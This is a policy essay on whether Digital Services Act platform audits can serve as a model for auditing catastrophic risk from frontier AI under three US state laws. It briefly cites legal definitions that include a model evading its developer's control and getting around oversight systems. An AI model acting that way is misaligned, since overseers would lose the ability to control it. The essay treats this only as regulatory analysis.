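# Platform harms and frontier AI catastrophic risk: how far the Digital Services Act audit can serve as a model

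## How a Digital Services Act audit works, and what counts as a catastrophic AI risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, is the European Union's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on the largest services, including Facebook, TikTok and Amazon. The companies that run them must find and reduce the risks their products create for society, and pay an independent firm to check once a year that they have complied. This yearly check, required by Article 37, is the DSA audit.

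Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws addressing the risk that such a model contributes to a disaster, for example by aiding a biological attack or escaping its developer's control. Illinois goes furthest by also requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The DSA audit is a natural precedent to examine because large technology companies must already open their systems to outsiders and publish the findings.

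### One audit cycle, from designation to publication

The cycle begins with a count of users. Under Article 33 of the Act, the strictest rules apply to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission (the EU's executive body) has designated as "very large" platforms or search engines (Council of the European Union, 2022). The Commission relies mainly on numbers that the company reports, but a company cannot avoid designation by withholding them. The rules take effect four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission must end the designation if the service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. In August 2026, according to Peers (2026), the Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT.

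By the day the duties begin, the company must have carried out its first risk assessment under Article 34. This is the company's own work. It has to identify and analyse the "systemic risks" that stem from its service or from the way people use it, and the Act names four groups of them:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
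- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The company must also examine how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms of service, advertising and data practices affect each risk. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

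These categories are too broad to measure directly. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), published before the Commission had written its audit rules, proposed making them measurable through scenarios in which an auditor can test each link. In its example, the recommender system behind the timeline heavily exposes a young adult in a personal crisis to content about self-harm, and the wider effect is a rise in mental health crises among young adults.

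Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks identified in the assessment. The Act lists possible measures and leaves the choice to the company, which might adjust its recommender system, remove illegal posts faster, verify users' ages or label deepfakes. The company must also consider how those measures affect fundamental rights, since a platform that deletes too much also does harm.

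Next the company chooses its auditor and pays for the work. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) names KPMG, EY and Deloitte among the firms that do it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), or the Delegated Regulation, sets out the detailed procedure. Before choosing, the company must check that a candidate is competent and independent. It may hire several firms, for instance one that understands algorithms and another that understands fundamental rights. The two sides then sign an agreement that lists every obligation under audit, the auditor's responsibilities, how the auditor will request data, the start and end dates, and a procedure for settling disputes. The auditor attaches this agreement to the final report.

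Before testing starts, the company gives the auditor its benchmarks and a description of its internal controls. Benchmarks here are the standards the company uses to check its own compliance, not the test scores that AI companies advertise. The company must also give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments. The auditor first estimates the audit risk, which is the chance that it will reach a wrong conclusion about compliance. This differs from the chance that the platform will harm someone, so a harmless reporting duty can carry a high audit risk if the records behind it are disorganized.

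The auditor uses that estimate to choose its methods. It examines the company's controls for each obligation, analyses the evidence on compliance, and runs its own tests wherever it has reasonable doubts. The Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to check whether the company, in its risk assessment, found the right risks, weighed their probability and severity appropriately, and tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also judge whether the mitigation measures are effective, in part by comparing how the company dealt with a risk before and after introducing them. These checks depend on the service having run long enough to leave records. The audit also covers every other duty in the Act's third chapter, from complaint handling to advertising archives, and any codes of conduct the company has signed.

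For each obligation, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence. "Positive" means that the company complied, and "negative" means that it did not. "Positive with comments" means that the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the verdict.

If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark too lax, the preamble to the Delegated Regulation indicates that the auditor should still conclude "positive with comments", so the platform passes with the auditor's doubt on the record. This has a limit, at least for mitigation, because Article 35 sets a standard independent of the platform's benchmark and the auditor has to judge effectiveness directly.

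The conclusions on single obligations then combine into an overall opinion by a strict rule. If an auditor examines forty obligations and finds thirty-nine positive and one negative, the overall opinion is negative. There is no averaging, so a material failure in transparency reporting sinks the opinion as surely as a failure to protect children. A reader who sees only the word "negative" learns very little about how bad things were. (Codes of conduct get separate opinions.)

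The rules let an auditor conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", but provide no grade for cases where the auditor cannot reach a conclusion. The auditor must then explain in the report why it could not attain reasonable assurance. Read literally, the rule for combining conclusions does not settle the overall grade, because thirty-nine positive conclusions and one missing conclusion would not meet the conditions for any of the three. This may be a minor drafting gap for platforms, but it would matter much more in a field where auditors often could not reach a conclusion.

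If the audit opinion is not positive, the report must include recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out. Within one month of receiving them, the company must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do, or justifies not following a recommendation and describes what it has done instead. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it along with the implementation report, the results of its risk assessment and its mitigation measures. It may remove confidential information and details that would weaken the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users, but regulators still receive the full version and the reasons for each removal.

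A negative audit opinion does not itself carry a penalty. Under the Delegated Regulation, audits are one of several sources of information for regulators, and the Commission decides whether a very large platform has broken the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, as Peers notes.

If, for example, OpenAI received the notification for ChatGPT in August 2026, its special duties and the first audited period both begin in December 2026. The auditor must complete its report within a year, by December 2027. Any implementation report follows by January 2028, and the documents must be public by March 2028. A risk assessment due in December 2026 might therefore reach the public about fifteen months later, although regulators should see it much sooner, since the company has to send it to them without undue delay. The audited period also has to end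 some time before the report is due, so that the auditor has time to work. The next audit covers the company's conduct in the remaining weeks or months, because its period starts where the previous one stopped.

### Catastrophic risk in three state laws

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes California's Senate Bill 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its act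 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the main duties do not apply until 2028.

The three laws share one definition almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California act, gives it in its first form. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or in which damage to property and loss of property exceed $1 billion. A frontier model, for this purpose, is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

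- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" may suggest. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies. The definition has no upper limit, so it covers both a gas attack on one building and a pandemic that kills millions. Two people arguing about catastrophic risk under these laws can have in mind events that differ in scale by a factor of a hundred thousand.

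The single-incident condition excludes many harms from the state definition. If a chatbot deepened the despair of a thousand users in separate conversations, and some of them took their own lives, the harm would fall outside the definition because no one incident would reach the threshold. The DSA, by contrast, includes serious harm to a person's mental well-being among the systemic risks and sets no minimum number of victims per event.

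A criminal who steers a model through a cyberattack step by step appears to fall outside the second route because a human is supervising the conduct, even if the attack causes billions of dollars in damage. The same level of help with a nerve agent would count, because the weapons route has no condition about human oversight. The laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

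The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in share value towards the $1 billion of damage. Levi and colleagues give New York's casualty threshold as 100 people, but the amended text sets it at more than fifty, as in the other two states.

The definition covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release. A model that no customer has used can therefore pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because someone might steal it or because the company's own staff use it internally. The state laws differ in this from the DSA, whose special duties start only once a service has tens of millions of users.

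### Safety frameworks

A safety framework sets out which capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The state laws require a "frontier AI framework" from every large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the findings that open the California act, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

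Under a framework, the developer defines a threshold, tests each new model against it, applies safeguards if the model reaches it, and reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. For example, a company might write that if a model can guide a person with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will not release it until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its refusals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models against theft, the response to serious incidents, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the systems that oversee it.

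The laws prescribe the topics a framework must cover and leave the content to the developer, including where to set the threshold and which tests show that a model has crossed it. The developer must then follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue cutoff, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue, a tenth of the DSA's ceiling on fines, and the share is smaller for larger companies.

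A framework therefore plays much the same part as a platform's benchmarks in a DSA audit, because the company writes the standard and others check the company against it. But the DSA also sets an outside test, that mitigation be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", while the framework duties in the state laws contain no comparable rule about how safe a model has to be. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the auditor will report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework duties.

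### The question

A DSA audit looks back over months in which millions of people used a service, and if the company has behaved badly, the effects are usually visible. Illegal posts stay up, children see things they should not, and users complain. A frontier developer might run its models for years without any incident near the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. This could be because its precautions work, or because nobody has yet tried the wrong thing with a capable enough model, and the first such incident may be irreversible. Even the state laws' duty to report "critical safety incidents" mostly applies after the fact, since three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. Can an audit developed around visible effects give justified confidence about a harm that may show no effect until it is too late, and if only some of its parts can, which ones?

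## What the platform audit assumes about harm and evidence

The European Commission wrote the Delegated Regulation for services that had been running for years and had tens of millions of users. Several of its provisions work only if the service has an operating history and harm leaves traces in it. A frontier developer may be able to supply an operating history that contains no traces of catastrophic harm.

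### A past period, old measurements and a sample

The audit period that Article 3 prescribes is always over by the time anyone reads the report. The second audit report of X (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and was published in late November, five months after that period ended. The auditor must record a breach that lasted for only part of the period, but no provision requires the auditor to assess whether the company will comply in July. Platform regulators can accept this because the next audit begins in July. The rule makes sense if recent conduct is a fair guide to conduct in the near future, and if a failure in the meantime can still be found and repaired a year later.

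Article 5 requires the company to give the auditor its benchmarks, its indicators for each obligation and "all present and historical measurements" of those indicators, so the company must already have been measuring something for some time. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* describes some of the benchmarks revealed in the first audit reports. Facebook takes "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. It treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content from the seventh infringement in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours. Holznagel finds the second benchmark surprisingly lenient, but an auditor can check Facebook's logs to see whether the company kept to it.

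Article 10 asks the auditor to set a materiality threshold in advance, the point beyond which errors, singly or together, would change the conclusion. Sekwenz and colleagues report that the accounting firm EY used a 5% error margin in Snapchat's first audit. That is sensible where a service makes thousands of similar decisions and no single one matters much. A platform that answers 4% of its complaints late has a fault worth mentioning but still has a working complaints system. The same tolerance would be absurd for attempts to get a model's help with a nerve agent. But Article 10 also lets the auditor express the threshold in words instead of as a percentage, and the auditor could treat one failure of a certain kind as material.

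When an auditor uses samples, Article 12 requires them to be representative, reflecting the whole audited period, changes to the service, personalised algorithms and, where relevant, groups such as minors. In the first round of audits, EY usually tested 25 items from any population of more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception among them. Deloitte tested 16 notices at the fashion retailer Zalando. Samples this small can represent the rest only if there are many notices, adverts or accounts and they are much alike. The material available to sample also shrinks over time: Sekwenz and colleagues cite research in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month, which would remove roughly a fifth within a year. An auditor with access to the company's archive should be better placed than an outside researcher, but only if the company kept what it deleted.

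Finally, the before-and-after comparison of mitigation measures in Article 14 concerns "how the risks were addressed". Read literally, this compares how the company handled the risk, not necessarily how much harm occurred. Either way, the comparison needs a period in which people used the service without the measure. Suppose a social network switches off autoplay for minors. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators coordinate, lists this among the measures that platforms now report. The auditor can compare how long under-18s watched before and after the change. A developer that releases a new model with its safeguards already in place has no such earlier period. It can test the model with and without the safeguards in a laboratory, but this gives a comparison between test results rather than periods of actual use.

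### Audit risk is about compliance

The Delegated Regulation divides audit risk into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance that the company breaks an obligation because of the nature of the service, how people use it and what the obligation requires. For example, a duty to answer millions of complaints in many languages is easier to break than a duty to publish a contact address. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct an error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses the error.

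The vocabulary comes from financial auditing, where auditors commonly multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Delegated Regulation gives no formula, so the risk figures here are only illustrative. Platforms must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to contest the decision. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), platforms failed this duty more often than any other in the second round, with a negative conclusion in 43% of reports. An auditor might therefore put the inherent risk at 50% and judge that the company's own checks would miss a problem 40% of the time. That leaves a 20% chance that a failure remains uncorrected when the audit begins. To reduce the chance of wrongly passing the company to 5%, the auditor needs a detection risk of 25%, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25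 = 0.05.

If the platform sent 5% of its decisions late, a random sample of 25 would contain no late ones about 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). That is slightly above the permitted detection risk of 25%, so the auditor would need 28 items. If the platform's checks missed 80% of problems, the permitted detection risk would halve to 12.5% and the auditor would need 41 items. This is why the Delegated Regulation ties the choice of tests to the strength of the platform's controls.

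Inherent and control risk are judgements, and two competent auditors could estimate them very differently. The product also covers only the mistake of passing a company that should have failed, whereas audit risk under the Delegated Regulation includes failing one that should have passed. The model also fits the DSA loosely, because control and detection risk under the DSA concern "misstatements", which are errors or omissions in what the company tells or shows the auditor. If a platform describes a weak safeguard accurately and completely, the auditor has no misstatement to detect but still has to decide whether the safeguard is good enough.

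None of the three factors measures the chance that somebody gets hurt. The terms are easy to confuse because platforms also use "inherent risk" in their own risk assessments, where it means the likelihood and severity of harm before any safeguards. They call the risk that remains after safeguards "residual risk". Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, collected some of these ratings. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at level five of five before its measures and level two after them. An auditor could correctly conclude that the measures were reasonable, proportionate and effective, and such material would still reach some users the next day.

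The same gap would exist for a frontier developer, with more at stake. Suppose that in 2028 an auditor in Illinois correctly concludes that a developer has substantially complied with the duties attached to its safety framework. The developer may still have set a capability threshold too high, or its tests may have missed something the model can do, and a week later the model could help someone spread a pathogen. Cutting the audit risk from 5% to 1% would have given the public better knowledge of the company's conduct, but it would have made the disaster less likely only to the extent that closer scrutiny made the company more careful.

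### Foreseeable effects, new features and crises

The DSA covers future harms as well as past ones, although the five provisions alone might suggest otherwise. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a company cannot leave out a risk merely because nothing has happened yet. Companies must also assess critical new features before launch, and the auditor must later check whether they picked the right features and assessed them properly. Under the crisis mechanism in Article 36, when there is a serious threat to public security or public health, the Commission can require a platform to assess how its service contributes to the threat and to take measures to prevent, eliminate or limit that contribution.

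The audit rules also allow evidence that does not depend on anyone having been harmed. The preamble to the Delegated Regulation lists tests in simulated environments and adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to defeat a system. Under the preamble, auditors of chat features built on large language models should first examine the company's controls, and should combine several methods where those controls are weak.

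In practice, the DSA has been applied with less foresight than its text permits. The best test is the duty to assess new features before launch. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that auditors in at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment. They did not say that a particular feature should have had one, which would have meant deciding what counts as a "critical impact". A year later, KPMG still saw room for improvement in how platforms assessed new products and functions. The crisis mechanism applies only once a serious threat has appeared, and the audit of the company's response comes later still.

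Companies also rely on past events when they estimate probability. Watolla notes that TikTok scores the probability of a risk partly by its "historical volume", and that Google takes frequency into account. A harm that has never occurred on the service will therefore tend to score low, however plausible it is. Companies do sometimes anticipate new risks. In 2025 most of them rated AI as an emerging threat, and in the 2026 assessments they discuss generative AI in connection with all kinds of harm, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. But by 2025 it took little foresight to worry about generative AI. X, which is under investigation over non-consensual sexual images from its own chatbot, Grok, discussed such images mostly as something that people make elsewhere.

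The European Board must publish a yearly overview of the most prominent systemic risks. Watolla makes the stronger charge that the Board confined its first report, published in November 2025, to risks that had already materialised, and so gave up the part of the Act meant to anticipate harm. This is not supported by the evidence offered, which is the Board's statement that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The statement appears to mean the reverse, that the Board was listing risks without claiming that they had turned into harm. The second report, from July 2026, repeats the sentence just after a reminder that a risk of harm differs from harm that occurs.

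Watolla also criticises the Board for mostly summarising what companies and civil society groups had told it, without examining which risks were more common or more serious on which services. This criticism holds up better. A reader learns that a risk exists, but not how likely it is or how many times it has occurred.

### What three rounds of audits tested

The contrast with frontier AI also depends on platform harm being easy to observe. The audits published so far provide little evidence that it is, partly because the auditors seldom tried to observe harm.

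The first round of audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services. On average, auditors found the companies compliant with more than 85% of the requirements, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. But Albert reviewed how all 19 reports covered Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and found mostly procedural checks. Auditors confirmed that the company had documented its process, linked each risk to a measure, and produced paperwork that matched the formal requirements. Holznagel describes how EY, auditing YouTube, inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds YouTube had used to rate its risks. The report gives no sign that EY questioned those criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

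For four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), the auditors gave no conclusion on these central duties at all. The Commission was already investigating the companies, and an industry group of audit firms had advised its members that in many such cases they should hold back, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act and argues that an open investigation is a reason to look harder. The consultancy FTI Consulting did look. It was auditing X, which was also under investigation, and issued the only negative conclusions of the round on systemic risk. X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and data use affected the risks, and it claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks that it could not produce. Those are serious findings, and they too are largely about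 missing analysis and missing documents. (X hired a different auditor for the next round.)

Auditors also did little testing of the systems through which harm would reach people. EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance of any kind on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that involve algorithms, including the ban on advertising based on profiling to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In Meta's audits, reasonable certainty meant the age the user had typed in. YouTube's auditors reported that the service sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but published neither the method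 nor an accuracy figure. KPMG was more candid, reporting that it could not tell whether TikTok's recommender system had responded properly to users' choices throughout the audited period because it could not get enough evidence on all the changes made to the system.

TikTok's daily screen time limit shows how much an audit can miss when it checks only that a measure exists. TikTok's risk assessment presented the tool as a way for minors and their parents to set limits. Neither the assessment nor the audit considered whether it works, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. Documents released in US litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected tools of this kind to make little difference to harmful use by minors, but the audit did not bring this evidence out.

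Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined how auditors verified the companies' transparency data in the 19 first-round reports and found significant problems there too, although these figures should be among the easier things to audit.

The results looked better in the second round, published in late 2025. KPMG counted negative conclusions on 6% of obligations, down from 11%, and positive ones on 79%, up from 72%. The three grades add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG audits platforms under the DSA and so has an interest in the system's reputation, but not all its figures are favorable. Articles 34 and 35 still drew some of the most comments, which KPMG says is because of their broad and subjective wording, and 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. One of them was X, whose new auditor reached no negative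 conclusion on any obligation but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed how platforms had assessed risks to elections and public debate in that round. They found that the companies had consolidated what they did the first time and learned little. They asked for measurable indicators so that outsiders could verify whether mitigation works.

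The third round of audits is still being published, and Scott and Jahangir warned on 1 December 2026 that these documents do not establish whether companies keep their users safe. The round does contain one firm judgement on substance. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. As Scott and Jahangir describe it, the finding rested on a missing safeguard and a poor justification for its absence. FTI did not have to show how many children had used the site or how it had affected them.

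That last question would have been very hard to answer, because many platform harms are gradual and have several causes. If a fifteen-year-old sleeps badly and grows anxious over a year, the platform's records will show the hours of use, but not how the year would have gone without the platform. Experts disagree even on how serious the risk of disinformation is, and a yearly audit is not going to settle that. According to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, some argue that disinformation campaigns succeed mainly through the public reaction to them, so politicians and journalists who warn about them may make things worse.

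### Where the difference is one of kind

Much of the weakness in the platform audits comes from lack of effort, access and guidance, and a determined auditor could reduce it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends drawing on user surveys, which some platforms already run, and on the results of companies' own product experiments. For example, a company with millions of teenage users could test whether a screen-time limit shortens screen time by giving the tool to some of them and withholding it from others, and it would have an answer within weeks.

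However diligent, an auditor of catastrophic AI risk cannot gather the kind of evidence available for platform harms. Every conversation with a model may be on file, but there are no past catastrophes from which to draw a representative sample, and no before-and-after comparison to make. This difference in kind affects the parts of the audit that estimate harm from its past frequency. How much a long run without incidents can prove is a separate, statistical question.

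The remaining differences are mostly of degree. Both the DSA and the state AI laws require companies to consider foreseeable harm that has not yet happened, and under both, companies write much of the standard they are held to. An auditor of a frontier developer could find, much as FTI did, that a safeguard is missing or a risk assessment lacks substance, without waiting for someone to be harmed. Such an auditor would learn little from the routine parts of the DSA audit, such as checking samples of 25 complaints. The work would be far more like auditing compliance with Articles 34 and 35, the part platform auditors have so far done worst, which involves judging whether a company has understood what its product might do and taken adequate precautions.

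## Which AI harms resemble platform harms

Only some AI harms resemble platform harms. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking all night does harm in much the same way as a social network, but one that helps someone culture a pathogen does not. Such cases differ in how often the harm occurs and who can see it.

### Three groups of harm

Some AI harms to users resemble platform harms, and companies have begun to list them. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 risk assessment added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce.

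These harms often happen on the company's own system, so it has records of them. But finding the right records takes more than the samples of 25 common in platform audits. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a user who is planning self-harm. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 such cases daily, yet a random sample of 25 would have only a 0.25% chance of containing one. The auditor would need the company's detection software to pick out likely cases, and would then have to check for cases it missed. If the software catches nine in ten, about one in 100,000 of the remaining conversations is a miss, so the auditor would have to review about 300,000 of them to expect to find three. That is too many to read by hand, though a language model could make a first pass. Reading private conversations about suicide also raises problems of its own.

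Records also cover only part of the harm. A log contains the conversation but not what the user did next. One company's model may produce a synthetic intimate image that spreads on another company's platform, so neither company can see everything that happened. TikTok labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that included all the synthetic content on the service. Evidence about platform harms commonly has the same gaps, and the remedies are also the same, namely better measurement and more access.

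Recurrent misuse, such as fraud and ordinary cybercrime, is also frequent but much harder to see. A scammer might ask a model for a polite email about a missed delivery, and nothing in the request would look criminal. Because the victim never learns which model wrote the message, nobody may ever connect the developer's record of the request to the bank's record of the loss. Misuse can also become harder to detect as models improve. The Chinese marketplace AliExpress wrote in its assessment that generative AI had made fake reviews increasingly hard to tell from real ones. Still, an offense repeated thousands of times leaves patterns, such as clusters of accounts or similar complaints from victims. An auditor can check how quickly a developer acted on a pattern and whether the pattern then faded. This is close to auditing how a marketplace deals with counterfeit goods, but with poorer data.

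Rare large-scale events differ from platform harms because auditors have no cases to count. If a model helps someone release a pathogen that kills thousands, the harm will be obvious, but no earlier audit could have sampled it.

The sorting applies to events rather than topics. Ransomware that closes one dental practice is recurrent misuse, but the same technique used against a country's hospitals on one day might cause more than $1 billion of damage and so meet the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The same safeguard in one model may protect against both attacks, which makes the sorting awkward to apply to a real company.

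### One company, two sets of rules

OpenAI is the hardest case because its products can contribute to harms in all three groups. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, this made it the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI therefore faces a DSA audit of ChatGPT, while its models fall under the state laws on catastrophic risk and the EU's AI Act.

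If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the designation, the first audited period starts four months later, on 31 December 2026, under Article 3(3) of the Delegated Regulation. This is consistent with the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, which gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), which gives the end of December.

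The report is due a year later, but the rule does not fix the day the audited period ends, so the auditor has some choice. X's first period ran for a full year, to 23 August 2024, according to its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024). The auditor began work in March, during the period, and finished three days after it ended. A similar arrangement for ChatGPT would cover almost all of 2027. X's second period lasted only about ten months, and one of that length for ChatGPT would end around the start of November. Either way, the audited period begins more than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Article 5 entitles the auditor to historical measurements, so it may see some from earlier years, but it will not give a conclusion on OpenAI's conduct in those years.

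The audit's scope is less certain, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI has fully integrated web search into ChatGPT. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of the search function in the EU, but these are only some of the people who use ChatGPT there. The chat function often answers without searching the web.

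If a seventeen-year-old asks ChatGPT about ways to hurt herself and it answers from web pages, its designation as a search engine clearly covers the exchange. The designation may not cover a follow-up answer that comes from the model alone. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering only the part that retrieves information. The Commission's treatment of Snapchat supports this reading, because it designated the social network but not the messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the matter open. Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case that the chat function is one. Their argument looks strong if the same model, with the same safety training, writes both kinds of answer, because an auditor could hardly assess one kind without learning about the other.

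On the broader reading, the audit would cover most of the continuous harms to users, including harm to minors and to mental well-being. Even on the narrower reading, it would cover several issues like those on platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, and account for the advertising it recently announced for ChatGPT across Europe.

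The audit might also touch on rare events. The phrase "public security" in Article 34 could cover a search answer that helps someone build a weapon. The Act also requires an assessment of critical new features before launch. When the Commission extended its investigation of X to the chatbot Grok in January 2026, it asked whether X had made such an assessment, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*. By the same logic, OpenAI might have to assess a much stronger model before putting it into ChatGPT, and the auditor would check whether it had done so properly.

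But Article 34 concerns risks that stem from the service, its related systems or the way people use it. It does not obviously cover a model that only OpenAI's staff use, or a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs it elsewhere. The audit also excludes the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, because it covers only codes and crisis protocols made under the DSA. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for examining a company's most visible system and missing a riskier one. A DSA auditor could be right about ChatGPT even if the audit did not cover OpenAI's most dangerous model.

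Recital 118, in the AI Act's preamble, makes this gap matter more. Under the recital, a company that builds a model into a very large platform or search engine is presumed to have fulfilled the AI Act's corresponding duties, because it already manages risk under the DSA. The presumption does not apply if "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. Weapons assistance and loss of control should often meet that exception, but only if somebody looks for them, and a DSA auditor has little reason to. The exception's reach also depends on the meaning of "systemic risk", a term the two laws use differently.

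### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA lists four groups of systemic risk without defining the term, and its duties apply to services with enough users. Under the AI Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to products that others build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The two regimes are otherwise much alike. Palumbo's *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* points out that under both, companies assess the risks and the Commission alone supervises them.

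Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the DSA defines systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They start from finance, where a systemic risk spreads from one institution to others until the whole system is in trouble. Because such a risk depends on how the parts of a system interact, the abilities of a single model are the wrong starting point for a definition. A definition based on them also leaves out harm from ordinary models, such as the image generators well short of the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of real women. On the reading of the AI Act that Hacker and colleagues think will prevail, a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. If old and new models are about equally good at producing fake nudes, the risk does not qualify,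 however many people it harms.

They add that a model at the frontier this year may no longer be "most advanced" next year, and so fall outside the definition, even if people use it exactly as before. The definition also requires an impact on the market, which fits badly with harms such as discrimination or damage to democratic debate. The DSA has neither limitation.

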